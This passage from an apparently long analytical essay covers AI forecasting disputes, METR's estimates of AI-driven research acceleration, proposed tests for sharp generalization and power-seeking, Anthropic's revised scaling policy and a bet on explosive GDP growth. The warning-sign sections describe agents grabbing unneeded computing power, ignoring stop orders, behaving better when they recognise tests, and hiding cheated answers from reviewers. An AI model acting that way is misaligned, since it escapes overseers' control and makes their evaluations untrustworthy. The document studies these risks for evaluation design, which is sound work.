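The team gave its lowest component score, 17%, to AI software uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. This component caused the most argument. Newman argued that it was the most important part of the forecast, since the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the initial uplift.

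An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the team thought in early 2025 that AI was making research 1.20 times as fast, and expected this to reach 1.50 by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Uplift rose by 0.05 if measured from the original estimate of 1.20, which is 17% of the predicted increase of 0.30. It rose by 0.20, or 67% of the predicted increase, if measured from the corrected estimate of 1.05.

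Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that the 17% doesn't mean uplift was growing at about a sixth of the expected speed. But a weaker version of Newman's point still holds. In the example, research is going 1.25 times as fast at the end of the year instead of 1.50 times, so the feedback loop is weaker than the scenario requires, even if it is strengthening at a respectable rate. The team also has to estimate uplift rather than observe it, so the most important component is the hardest for readers to check.

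By August, with more data, the team put the overall pace at 70–90%.

### How the forecasts moved afterwards

The team has also published new forecasts as evidence has come in. The table shows some of them, but the rows cover different milestones.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Larsen) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
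| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors think it likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It defines a superhuman AI researcher by the same comparison with the company's research staff.

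The joint statement came out when these forecasts gave unusually late dates. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a group that contributed to the original forecast, recounts that Kokotajlo and Lifland drifted towards FutureSearch's more conservative dates during 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026. So some of the agreement of November 2025 was temporary.

The largest move followed a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the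 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Because they had written that number down, they could see at once that their model was wrong, and they published new forecasts within a week.

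Kokotajlo and Lifland signed the joint statement and are also authors of the update, but the update's new forecasts are hard to reconcile with the statement. If there is a 35–65% chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything before 2028, the chance before 2029 must be at least as high. Anyone near the top of that range can no longer say that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029, unless they expect a deliberate slowdown, which the forecasts assume will not happen.

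It is less clear how much the METR report should change everyone else's views. The 80% is a guess. METR thinks growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version. Most of the tests behind the score have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on such tasks but don't think it will lead to an explosion in AI's general abilities, so for them the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects responses from several people who now expect faster progress, but notes that many sceptics remain.

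The joint statement could have supplied a test here. Its signatories predicted that, before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up the research as a whole, "but not dramatically so". They didn't say how large a speedup would be dramatic, so each camp can decide for itself whether a speedup of 1.7 counts.

### Asking the same experts again and again

The *AI 2027* team's record covers a handful of people who share a worldview. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects separate predictions from a much broader group. The institute recruited 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel began in 2025, and the institute plans to send the experts a new survey every month for three years.

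In the first results, the median expert expected AI to have about as much impact by 2040 as electricity or the car, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison. Experts expected faster progress than the public did, but slower than the heads of leading AI companies have predicted. The institute found no systematic differences between professions such as economics and computer science, so the split between the camps does not simply follow people's training.

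Many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, so the panel has so far shown more about what experts believe than about how accurate they are. Its main advantage for settling disagreements is that the same people answer repeatedly. If a report like METR's appears between two surveys, the institute can see whether those who expected slow progress moved towards the others. It has to compare individual answers to do this, because the median can stay the same while the two ends of the panel move apart.

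### Choosing between shared and opposed predictions

Predictions that both camps share are useful to governments immediately, because lawmakers can act on advice based on them without working out which camp is right. For example, both camps expect AI to remain unreliable for some years and regard alignment as unsolved, so they could jointly recommend keeping AI from controlling critical systems, auditing developers independently and protecting whistleblowers.

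To find out which camp is right, a drafter needs predictions that one side would refuse to sign. The joint statement has the start of one in a footnote about flights. The *AI 2027* side thinks AI will probably overcome the kind of failure described there within ten years, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it will likely take much longer. Adding a pass mark and a probability from each side would turn this disagreement into a usable prediction, but it might not resolve until 2035.

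The research papers offer a faster test. Each camp could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2027, the original researchers will judge at least ten of twenty agent-written papers good enough to publish. If the *AI 2027* team gave this a 70% chance and Kapoor and Narayanan gave it 15%, ten or more publishable papers would favour the first view by 4.7 to 1, and fewer than ten would favour the second by 2.8 to 1. Lawmakers would have little to act on before 2028, but CRUX would get the adversarial collaborators it is looking for.

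## Specifying warning signs of sharp generalization and power-seeking

An agent that wrote ten publishable papers would show that AI can do research, but not how AI would behave with more ability and freedom. Two developments worry pessimists most. In *sharp generalization*, an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains, but its good behaviour may not. In *power-seeking*, a system acquires resources, access or influence that its task and its operators did not grant. Both are easy to describe so vaguely that people can keep arguing about whether an event counts.

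### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares gave the best-known account of sharp generalization in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team will eventually train an AI that can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them. He called this the "sharp left turn" and expected the AI's good behaviour to fail at the same moment.

His analogy is human evolution, which he used again in his book with Yudkowsky. Humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never selected for the ability to build rockets. But when they became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

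Soares thinks an AI's abilities generalize further than its good behaviour because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, while nothing comparable aligns its aims with its developers'. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from the game, and also teaches it to answer moral questions well. The training works until the AI becomes far more capable, when it keeps its habits of clear thinking but loses its willingness to be shut down. This doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

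Quintin Pope objects in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned died with it until people could pass knowledge on through culture. AI systems learn from that culture from the start, so they have no similar leap to make. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the view, opposite to Soares's, that good behaviour generalizes further than ability. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. If developers keep correcting a system as it enters a new field, its behaviour can keep pace with its ability. If it learns alone, failed experiments will correct its mistakes about physics but not its aims.

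### Why many goals reward power

An AI can seek power as a means to some other goal. Whether it is trying to cure a disease or win a lawsuit, it will usually do better with more money and computing power, and it can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later named the idea "instrumental convergence". Soares uses it to explain why training an AI to accept shutdown would fail.

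The argument shows that power is useful, but not that a trained system will pursue it. A system might care only about its current task, or might have learned that taking things without permission is wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to URIBurner's machine-written summary of the report, none of the companies had observed long-term power-seeking goals in training or in real use, though METR acknowledged gaps in the monitoring.

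The table shows what each development might look like before it became catastrophic.

| | Early warning sign | What optimists expect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp generalization | One new model improves greatly in many fields that nobody trained it in, and ignores limits there that it respects elsewhere | Steadier gains, with good behaviour carrying over or failing in ways that developers can fix |
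| Power-seeking | An agent takes money, computing power or access that its task does not need, and tries to keep it | Unauthorised taking only as a shortcut to finish a task, and less of it as training improves |

Soares doubts that the first row will give much warning. He expects models to keep improving on alignment tests before a sharp left turn, and he said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could describe those levels only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it". He conceded that sceptics are therefore liable to stay sceptical until it is too late.

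### Six things to fix in advance

To turn a vague sign into a testable one, the two sides have to agree on:

- **Behaviour.** They describe what the system must do so precisely that a stranger reading the logs could recognise it.
- **Setting.** They say whether the system is doing real work or taking a test, and what it can reach. A test can affect real people, as when a Claude model attacked a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026.
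- **Prompting and training.** They say whether anyone may ask for the behaviour, hint at it or train the system towards it.
- **Comparison rate.** They measure how often the same thing happens when the feared cause is absent.
- **Threshold.** They say how many cases must occur, out of how many, and by when.
- **Probabilities.** Each side states its own chance that the system will reach the threshold.

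The comparison rate is the easiest part to forget. Forty unauthorised logins might be alarming, or might be normal for a careless agent given thousands of jobs.

### An example about taking resources

"AI systems will start grabbing resources" could become the following test, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

By 31 December 2027, an auditor gives a company's best agent 10,000 routine office jobs. In half of them, the agent can reach an account with a lot of computing power that would not help with the job, and in the other half it can reach an archive of old canteen menus. The instructions forbid the agent to use either, and nobody hints that it should. The company certifies that it has not trained the agent to acquire resources. The warning sign appears if the agent uses the computing account, or saves the login for later, in at least 25 jobs, and does so at least three times as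 often as it opens the menus.

The rate at which the agent opens the menus serves as the baseline. An agent that tries everything within reach will open them about as often as it uses the computing account, while a power-seeking agent should use the account more often. If the agent is merely careless and breaks each rule about once in 500 jobs, the auditor should expect it to use the account about ten times in 5,000 jobs. If the jobs are independent, a careless agent would use the account 25 or more times in fewer than one in 20,000 trials of 5,000 jobs.

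Suppose a pessimist gives a 30% chance that the sign will appear and an optimist gives 5%. If it appears, the evidence favours the pessimist's view by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the optimist's view by only about 1.4 to 1 (95% to 70%). The pessimist may have chosen 30% rather than 60% because the agent might realise it is being tested. In that case the forecast already accounts for that possibility, and the pessimist can't use it again to dismiss a negative result.

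### An example about a jump in ability

A test for sharp generalization runs into the problem Cotra raised about transfer, that outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. One way round this is to invent the subjects. The numbers are again illustrative:

Before 2028, an independent group could invent 20 subjects, including a board game, a legal code and the chemistry of an imaginary planet, keep them private, and test each new flagship model from one developer on them. If models had previously gained an average of 4 percentage points per release, a gain of at least 25 points in at least 15 subjects in a single release would count as a jump. The group would also interrupt 1,000 of the tasks with an order to stop. If earlier models had obeyed 99% of the time and the new model obeyed less than 90% of the time, that would count as a failure of good behaviour to carry over.

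Nobody may tell the model to resist the order or train it to do so. There are three possible results, with these invented forecasts:

| Result | Pessimist | Optimist | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 70% | 90% | Optimist, 1.3 to 1 |
| Jump, and the model still obeys | 10% | 9% | Pessimist, 1.1 to 1 |
| Jump, and obedience fails | 20% | 1% | Pessimist, 20 to 1 |

If the group recorded only whether there was a jump, a jump would favour the pessimist's view by 3 to 1 (30% to 10%). That ratio combines two very different results, which the group can separate by also recording obedience. A jump with obedience intact is almost no evidence for either side, however startling it is.

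Someone with Soares's views could object that board games and imaginary chemistry are too far from the abilities that would let an AI reshape the world. That objection is fair if made before the test, but the objector should then say which abilities would be close enough, and how much a jump in ability without misbehaviour would reassure them.

### What makes the signs ambiguous

Some test scenarios leave an agent almost no alternative to the behaviour being tested. If testers tell an agent that nothing matters except finishing its work, and make theft the only way to finish, a high rate of theft mostly reflects that pressure. URIBurner reports that METR attributed hostile behaviour in toy scenarios to artificial incentives. Testers can check for this by removing one pressure at a time. Pessimists may answer that real jobs also have deadlines and conflicting orders, so the two sides should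 agree beforehand on what counts as realistic pressure.

Systems may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a summary of an earlier METR review, includes the same concern. In the example about computing accounts, suppose the agent would break the rule in 1% of real jobs but recognises 80% of the test jobs and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor would find about 10 cases instead of 50, and the warning sign would not appear. Records of real work are less prone to this problem, but testers have less control over what the agent encounters there.

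The opposite problem is that ordinary cheating can look like power-seeking. Training rewards an agent for passing, so it may learn to pass by any available means. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. An agent that takes extra computing power during a test may be doing so only to pass. The computing account in the example is therefore no help with the agent's job, so that cheating can't explain taking it. Cheating can still be relevant to the larger dispute, since an agent that hides it is deceiving its overseers. URIBurner mentions an Anthropic agent that thought about human reviewers while making a cheated answer look plausible. Optimists may think developers can train such behavior away, while pessimists may see it as an early step toward something worse.

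Small samples can mislead in both directions. If an agent never seeks power in 300 independent jobs, its true rate of power-seeking could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would complete 300 jobs without an incident about one time in 20. At a 1% rate, a company running a million jobs a day would have 10,000 incidents a day.

Jumps in ability are even harder to judge, since companies release only a few models a year. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines how far Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rose above the earlier trend in a combined benchmark score. Anthropic had fitted that trend to just eight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored only about one point above it. A reader could have dismissed Mythos as a one-off until METR's November report, which included unreleased models, found a sustained acceleration. None of this tested sharp generalization in Soares's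 sense, because the score does not separate domains the models were trained on from new ones.

### Signs that trigger an action

Some developers have gone further and said what they will do if a warning sign appears. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

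Governments have mostly asked companies for the frameworks and left them much freedom to choose their own thresholds and responses. Anthropic (2026) notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

One of Anthropic's early thresholds, an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, was closely related to the fear of power-seeking. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had first described did not require the stricter safeguards, and replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. The company may simply have learned more about the danger, but anyone who had treated the threshold as a firm line could no longer rely on it.

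Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to plausibly carry out sabotage that could greatly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. All four describe what a system could do, so a model can cross them without misbehaving. These thresholds give warning before an agent steals something, but they provide little evidence about whether it is inclined to steal.

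### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
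- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve. The policy adds that if careful developers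 paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments from any AI company worthless. Many expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not to let it interfere much with its business plans.

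Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but competition was an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is hard. If a company can withdraw its promise as that time approaches, outsiders should give less weight to its next one. The argument from ambiguity is weaker, because a company can deal with an unclear threshold by acting when it might have crossed it. Anthropic says it did this with its safeguards, but the ambiguity weakened its case for asking others to do the same.

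### Applying the research threshold

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on wording. In February, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could make AI advance as far in one year as it did in two at the 2018–2024 pace. Readers could take this to mean that AI abilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. If half of progress comes from research and half from extra computing power, doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the speed at which abilities improve.

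Anthropic judged in February that its models were below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report behind this judgement relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A report on Webull adds that the company had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August report went further and called a speed-up of more than a factor of two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

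In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Other outsiders cannot easily check these claims because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

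Even so, on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes a trial rule that makes staff wait 14 days before using a new model for research that increases AI's abilities. Amodei wants a law that could require waits of up to 90 days.

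The delay is some evidence against the critics who expected nothing that would interfere with business. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, so nobody could have predicted either from its published thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. To make that a usable warning sign, Anthropic would have to name the evidence that would convince it. For example, it could promise to start no new training for 90 days if an outside evaluator with full access twice estimated the speed-up at more than a factor of two, or found Anthropic's agents taking computing power that their work did not need.

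## Writing the terms of a bet on transformative AI

Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, but two bettors who want opposite outcomes have to agree on the wording before either risks any money. Each has a reason to look for loopholes that favour the other.

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed on X to bet against an AI-driven explosion in US growth. Within two days five people had agreed terms, which they set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per capita, the country's output per person after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise the other side wins. The wager consists of three separate bets at odds of 4 to 1, so each person knows whom to pay:

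| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's, and Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. Alex Tabarrok, who called a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that neither side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

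### What counts as 15% growth

Suppose the previous peak is $70,000 per person, which is about today's level according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The qualifying level is then $70,000 × 1.15 = $80,500. The bettors agreed on a percentage instead of a dollar figure because the peak will move. After five years of 2% growth, the peak would be about $77,300 and the qualifying level about $88,900.

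The peak means the highest quarterly figure up to a year before the quarter in question. Without this rule, MacAskill could have claimed to have won because of a recovery. If a slump cut output to $60,000 per person and the economy returned to $70,000 within a year, growth for that year would be 16.7%, although people would be no richer than before the slump.

Quarterly figures also avoid an argument about calendar years. If output per person stayed flat until the middle of 2030, rose by 15% over the next four quarters and then stayed flat again, the rise would count under the August terms. Comparing the average for 2031 with the average for 2030 would show growth of only about 11%, because the rise is spread across both years.

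The bettors named a single data series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly figure for real GDP per capita, and the price index the bureau uses to adjust it for inflation. Otherwise the loser could cite another agency's estimate, or another measure of inflation, with a different result. Measuring output per person also prevents anyone from winning just because immigration surged.

Under the terms of the bet, only human beings count as persons. If statisticians ever added AI systems to the population, output per head could fall during a boom. It would halve in a country with as many AI agents as people. This clause, which appears in a post by MacAskill, protects the side betting on fast growth, while the clause about recoveries, which appears in a post by Moll, protects the other side.

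The bet has a rule for close calls because the bureau publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP over about three months, and they often differ slightly. If an estimate of growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate. In the example, that range is $80,150 to $80,850. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet, so the loser can't delay payment in the hope of a favorable revision. Luck can still affect the result, since a first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet at once even if the third was 14.9%.

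Clear wording matters because even a bettor can misread a threshold. In 2023 Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, who wins if world output "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value" in any year before 2043. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a similar 130% test to define explosive growth. Exceeding 130% of the peak means growing by more than 30%, but Caplan defends his side in *Explosive Growth Bet* by asking how output could "more than double in a year". A phrase such as "at least 15% higher than the previous peak" is harder to misread.

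### Getting paid

If the figures for the second quarter of 2030 qualify, the bet settles in 2030. The losers can't ask to wait until 2034 in case growth reverses. The no-fast-growth side can't know that it has won until the bureau publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033.

The bettors adjust the payments for consumer price inflation from August 2026. If prices have risen by 25% when the bet settles, Moll's $40,000 becomes $50,000. Without that clause, high inflation would reduce the real value of the loser's payment, and both sides would have had to forecast inflation as well as growth.

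If MacAskill wins, the terms require Moll to give the money to an organisation working on AI safety and governance or on reducing existential risk, and they list examples, including METR and Redwood Research. That should prevent a quarrel about which causes qualify. But the terms also say the money goes to "a charity he chooses", without making clear whether "he" is MacAskill or Moll.

The bettors have not put money in escrow, where a third party would hold it until the result. That would have tied up $300,000 for more than seven years. They call the wager an honour commitment backed by reputation, so neither side can complain later that the other set nothing aside. They still face *counterparty risk*, the chance that the losing side does not or cannot pay. Albanie and Cohen both depend on Ho, who would owe them a total of $200,000 if they won. The terms also don't cover what happens if a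 bettor dies, whereas Caplan and Barnett agreed to call off their bet if either of them died.

### What odds of 4 to 1 mean

The *break-even probability* is the probability at which a bettor expects neither to gain nor to lose. For each dollar staked, the fast-growth side gains $4 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of a qualifying year, it breaks even when

4*p* = 1 − *p*

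which gives *p* = 1/5, or 20%. MacAskill should want the bet if he thinks a qualifying year is more likely than that, and Moll should want it if he thinks it less likely. The bet reveals nothing more precise about their beliefs. They might think 21% and 19%, or 70% and 1%.

This assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in a world of explosive growth as in an ordinary one. But a richer person gets less out of an extra dollar. If money is worth half as much to the winner in the fast-growth world, the $4 is worth only $2 in ordinary terms, and the equation becomes

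2*p* = 1 − *p*

The break-even probability rises to one third. In general it is 1 / (1 + 4*v*), where *v* is the value of a dollar in the fast-growth world compared with an ordinary one:

| Value of a dollar in the fast-growth world | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

The same discount makes the bet more attractive to Moll, who would pay in the world where money matters less. If money is worth half as much to him there too, he should accept unless he thinks the chance of a qualifying year is above one third. The 20% "implied probability" in the terms is right only if neither side discounts the money. With a discount of one half, the odds would have to be 8 to 1 to imply 20%.

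Halving the value of a dollar is a strong assumption for this bet. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. An extra 15% of output would then make a dollar worth about 87% as much, and the break-even probability would be only 22%. A dollar would be worth half as much only if the winner were twice as rich as otherwise, or expected to be soon. Early settlement helps because it pays the fast-growth side when the boom has barely begun. For MacAskill, the value depends on what $40,000 would do for AI safety at that moment, when the work might be more urgent than ever or might have more money than it could use.

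Money could even be worth more to some winners. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed. A winner who had just lost a job and owned few shares might value each dollar twice as much as before.

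Caplan and Barnett instead set their stakes in shares. If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him the value at that time of $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023, and if Caplan wins, Barnett owes him the value of $500 of the same shares. Caplan explains that if Barnett is right, $2,000 in cash "will be a trivial sum in 2043". Indexing to consumer prices, as the August bettors did, keeps a payment's purchasing power constant, while a stake in shares grows if the stock market rises with the boom. The stake could fail to keep up if most of the gains went to companies outside the index.

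### Different worlds with the same result

Moll could win the bet without AI having disappointed. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they expect the economy to limit the resulting growth. They argue that growth above 10% requires several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. There have to be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value, and AI has to speed up technological progress by automating research.

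| What happens by the end of 2033 | Result |
|---|---|
| AI progress slows down | No-fast-growth side wins |
| AI progresses quickly, but businesses adopt it slowly | No-fast-growth side wins |
| AI causes a boom, and people stay in control | Fast-growth side wins |
| AI causes a boom, then a catastrophe | Fast-growth side wins, if it collects in time |
| AI causes a catastrophe before any boom | Nobody pays |

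An invented example shows how little the result would help to distinguish between the first two rows. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to slow progress, 50% to fast progress with slow adoption and 20% to fast progress with fast adoption. They think a qualifying year has a 60% chance in the last case and no chance in the others. If no such year occurs, their probabilities become 34%, 57% and 9%, but fast progress with slow adoption is still five-thirds as likely as slow progress.

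People on the fast-growth side also disagree about danger. Barnett bets on explosive growth and rejects the case for doom, while MacAskill wants his winnings to go towards preventing existential catastrophes. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes the same point about investments. The AI safety advocates he knows mostly give bullish advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia, because they expect AI to be transformative whether or not it later kills everyone. In the last row of the table, nobody is left to collect the winnings. Bets on extinction itself have to solve this problem through the timing of payments.

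A conditional bet could separate slow progress from slow adoption. Each side would get its stake back unless a named panel found, by the end of 2030, that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work. That would test Moll's argument, since his side could then win only if growth stayed low despite highly capable AI. It would also address the main reason experts disagree about long-run growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that they differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive. But the bet might never take effect. The economists surveyed gave, on average, a 14% chance of AI that capable by 2030, so by their estimate there is about an 86% chance that the bettors would just get their money back.

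### An official figure or a trusted judge

Another of Caplan's bets, with Holden Karnofsky, does not rely on official figures. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, for at least one year through 2044, it is plausible that inflation-adjusted world output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six, before any discount for the value of money.

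Output has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. One year of 15% growth followed by 19 years at 3% would only double it, so a short boom that would win the August bet would not be enough. Steady 8% growth would win for Karnofsky without ever coming near 15%.

The lower threshold lets Karnofsky win in some disasters, including ones that don't involve AI, such as a nuclear war that halved world output. But a US collapse would count as a win for Moll if records were still being kept. If either man dies before the bet is settled, no money will be owed, though a reserve judge will still name a winner.

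Caplan decides whether the condition has come true, and he has to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of cases such as AI systems building enormous amounts in outer space for their own purposes, which might not appear in any country's GDP. Caplan has promised to count such production. Under the August terms, it would count only if the Bureau of Economic Analysis included it.

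Official figures are likely to be least reliable in the worlds where the fast-growth side should win. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post with the same title as the survey paper, some respondents who expected unusually high growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure, and a few thought the United States might no longer exist. A deeper problem is that a single number can't properly measure growth that consists mostly of new kinds of goods. The economist Phil Trammell explained this in an interview with Epoch AI by imagining an economy that produces only horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles its GDP, so with enough horses its GDP could exceed any figure. Yet its people would still be worse off than a middle-class American, who has things that no number of horses can replace.

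Trammell's argument also makes the bet harder to judge. If no single number captures the change, there is no true "conceptual" figure for Caplan to find, and he will have to choose among defensible ones with $5,000 of his own at stake. Karnofsky has some protection because he only has to show that his condition is plausibly true, and because a blatantly unfair ruling would damage Caplan's reputation. This may be good enough for two people who trust each other. Strangers would learn less from the ruling because it would partly reflect Caplan's opinion and they couldn't check it against a table.

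For a bet that is meant to inform other people, an official figure is the better default, with a judge in reserve in case it fails. The August bettors chose an official series and agreed that a neutral arbiter will settle the bet if the result is ambiguous or the bureau abandons the series, but they have not yet chosen the arbiter. If the series ended during a boom in 2031, each side would have a good idea which candidates favoured its position. Caplan named three reserve judges in order of priority, and the August bettors could do the same now, while neither side knows what the dispute would be about.

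### Where to put the threshold

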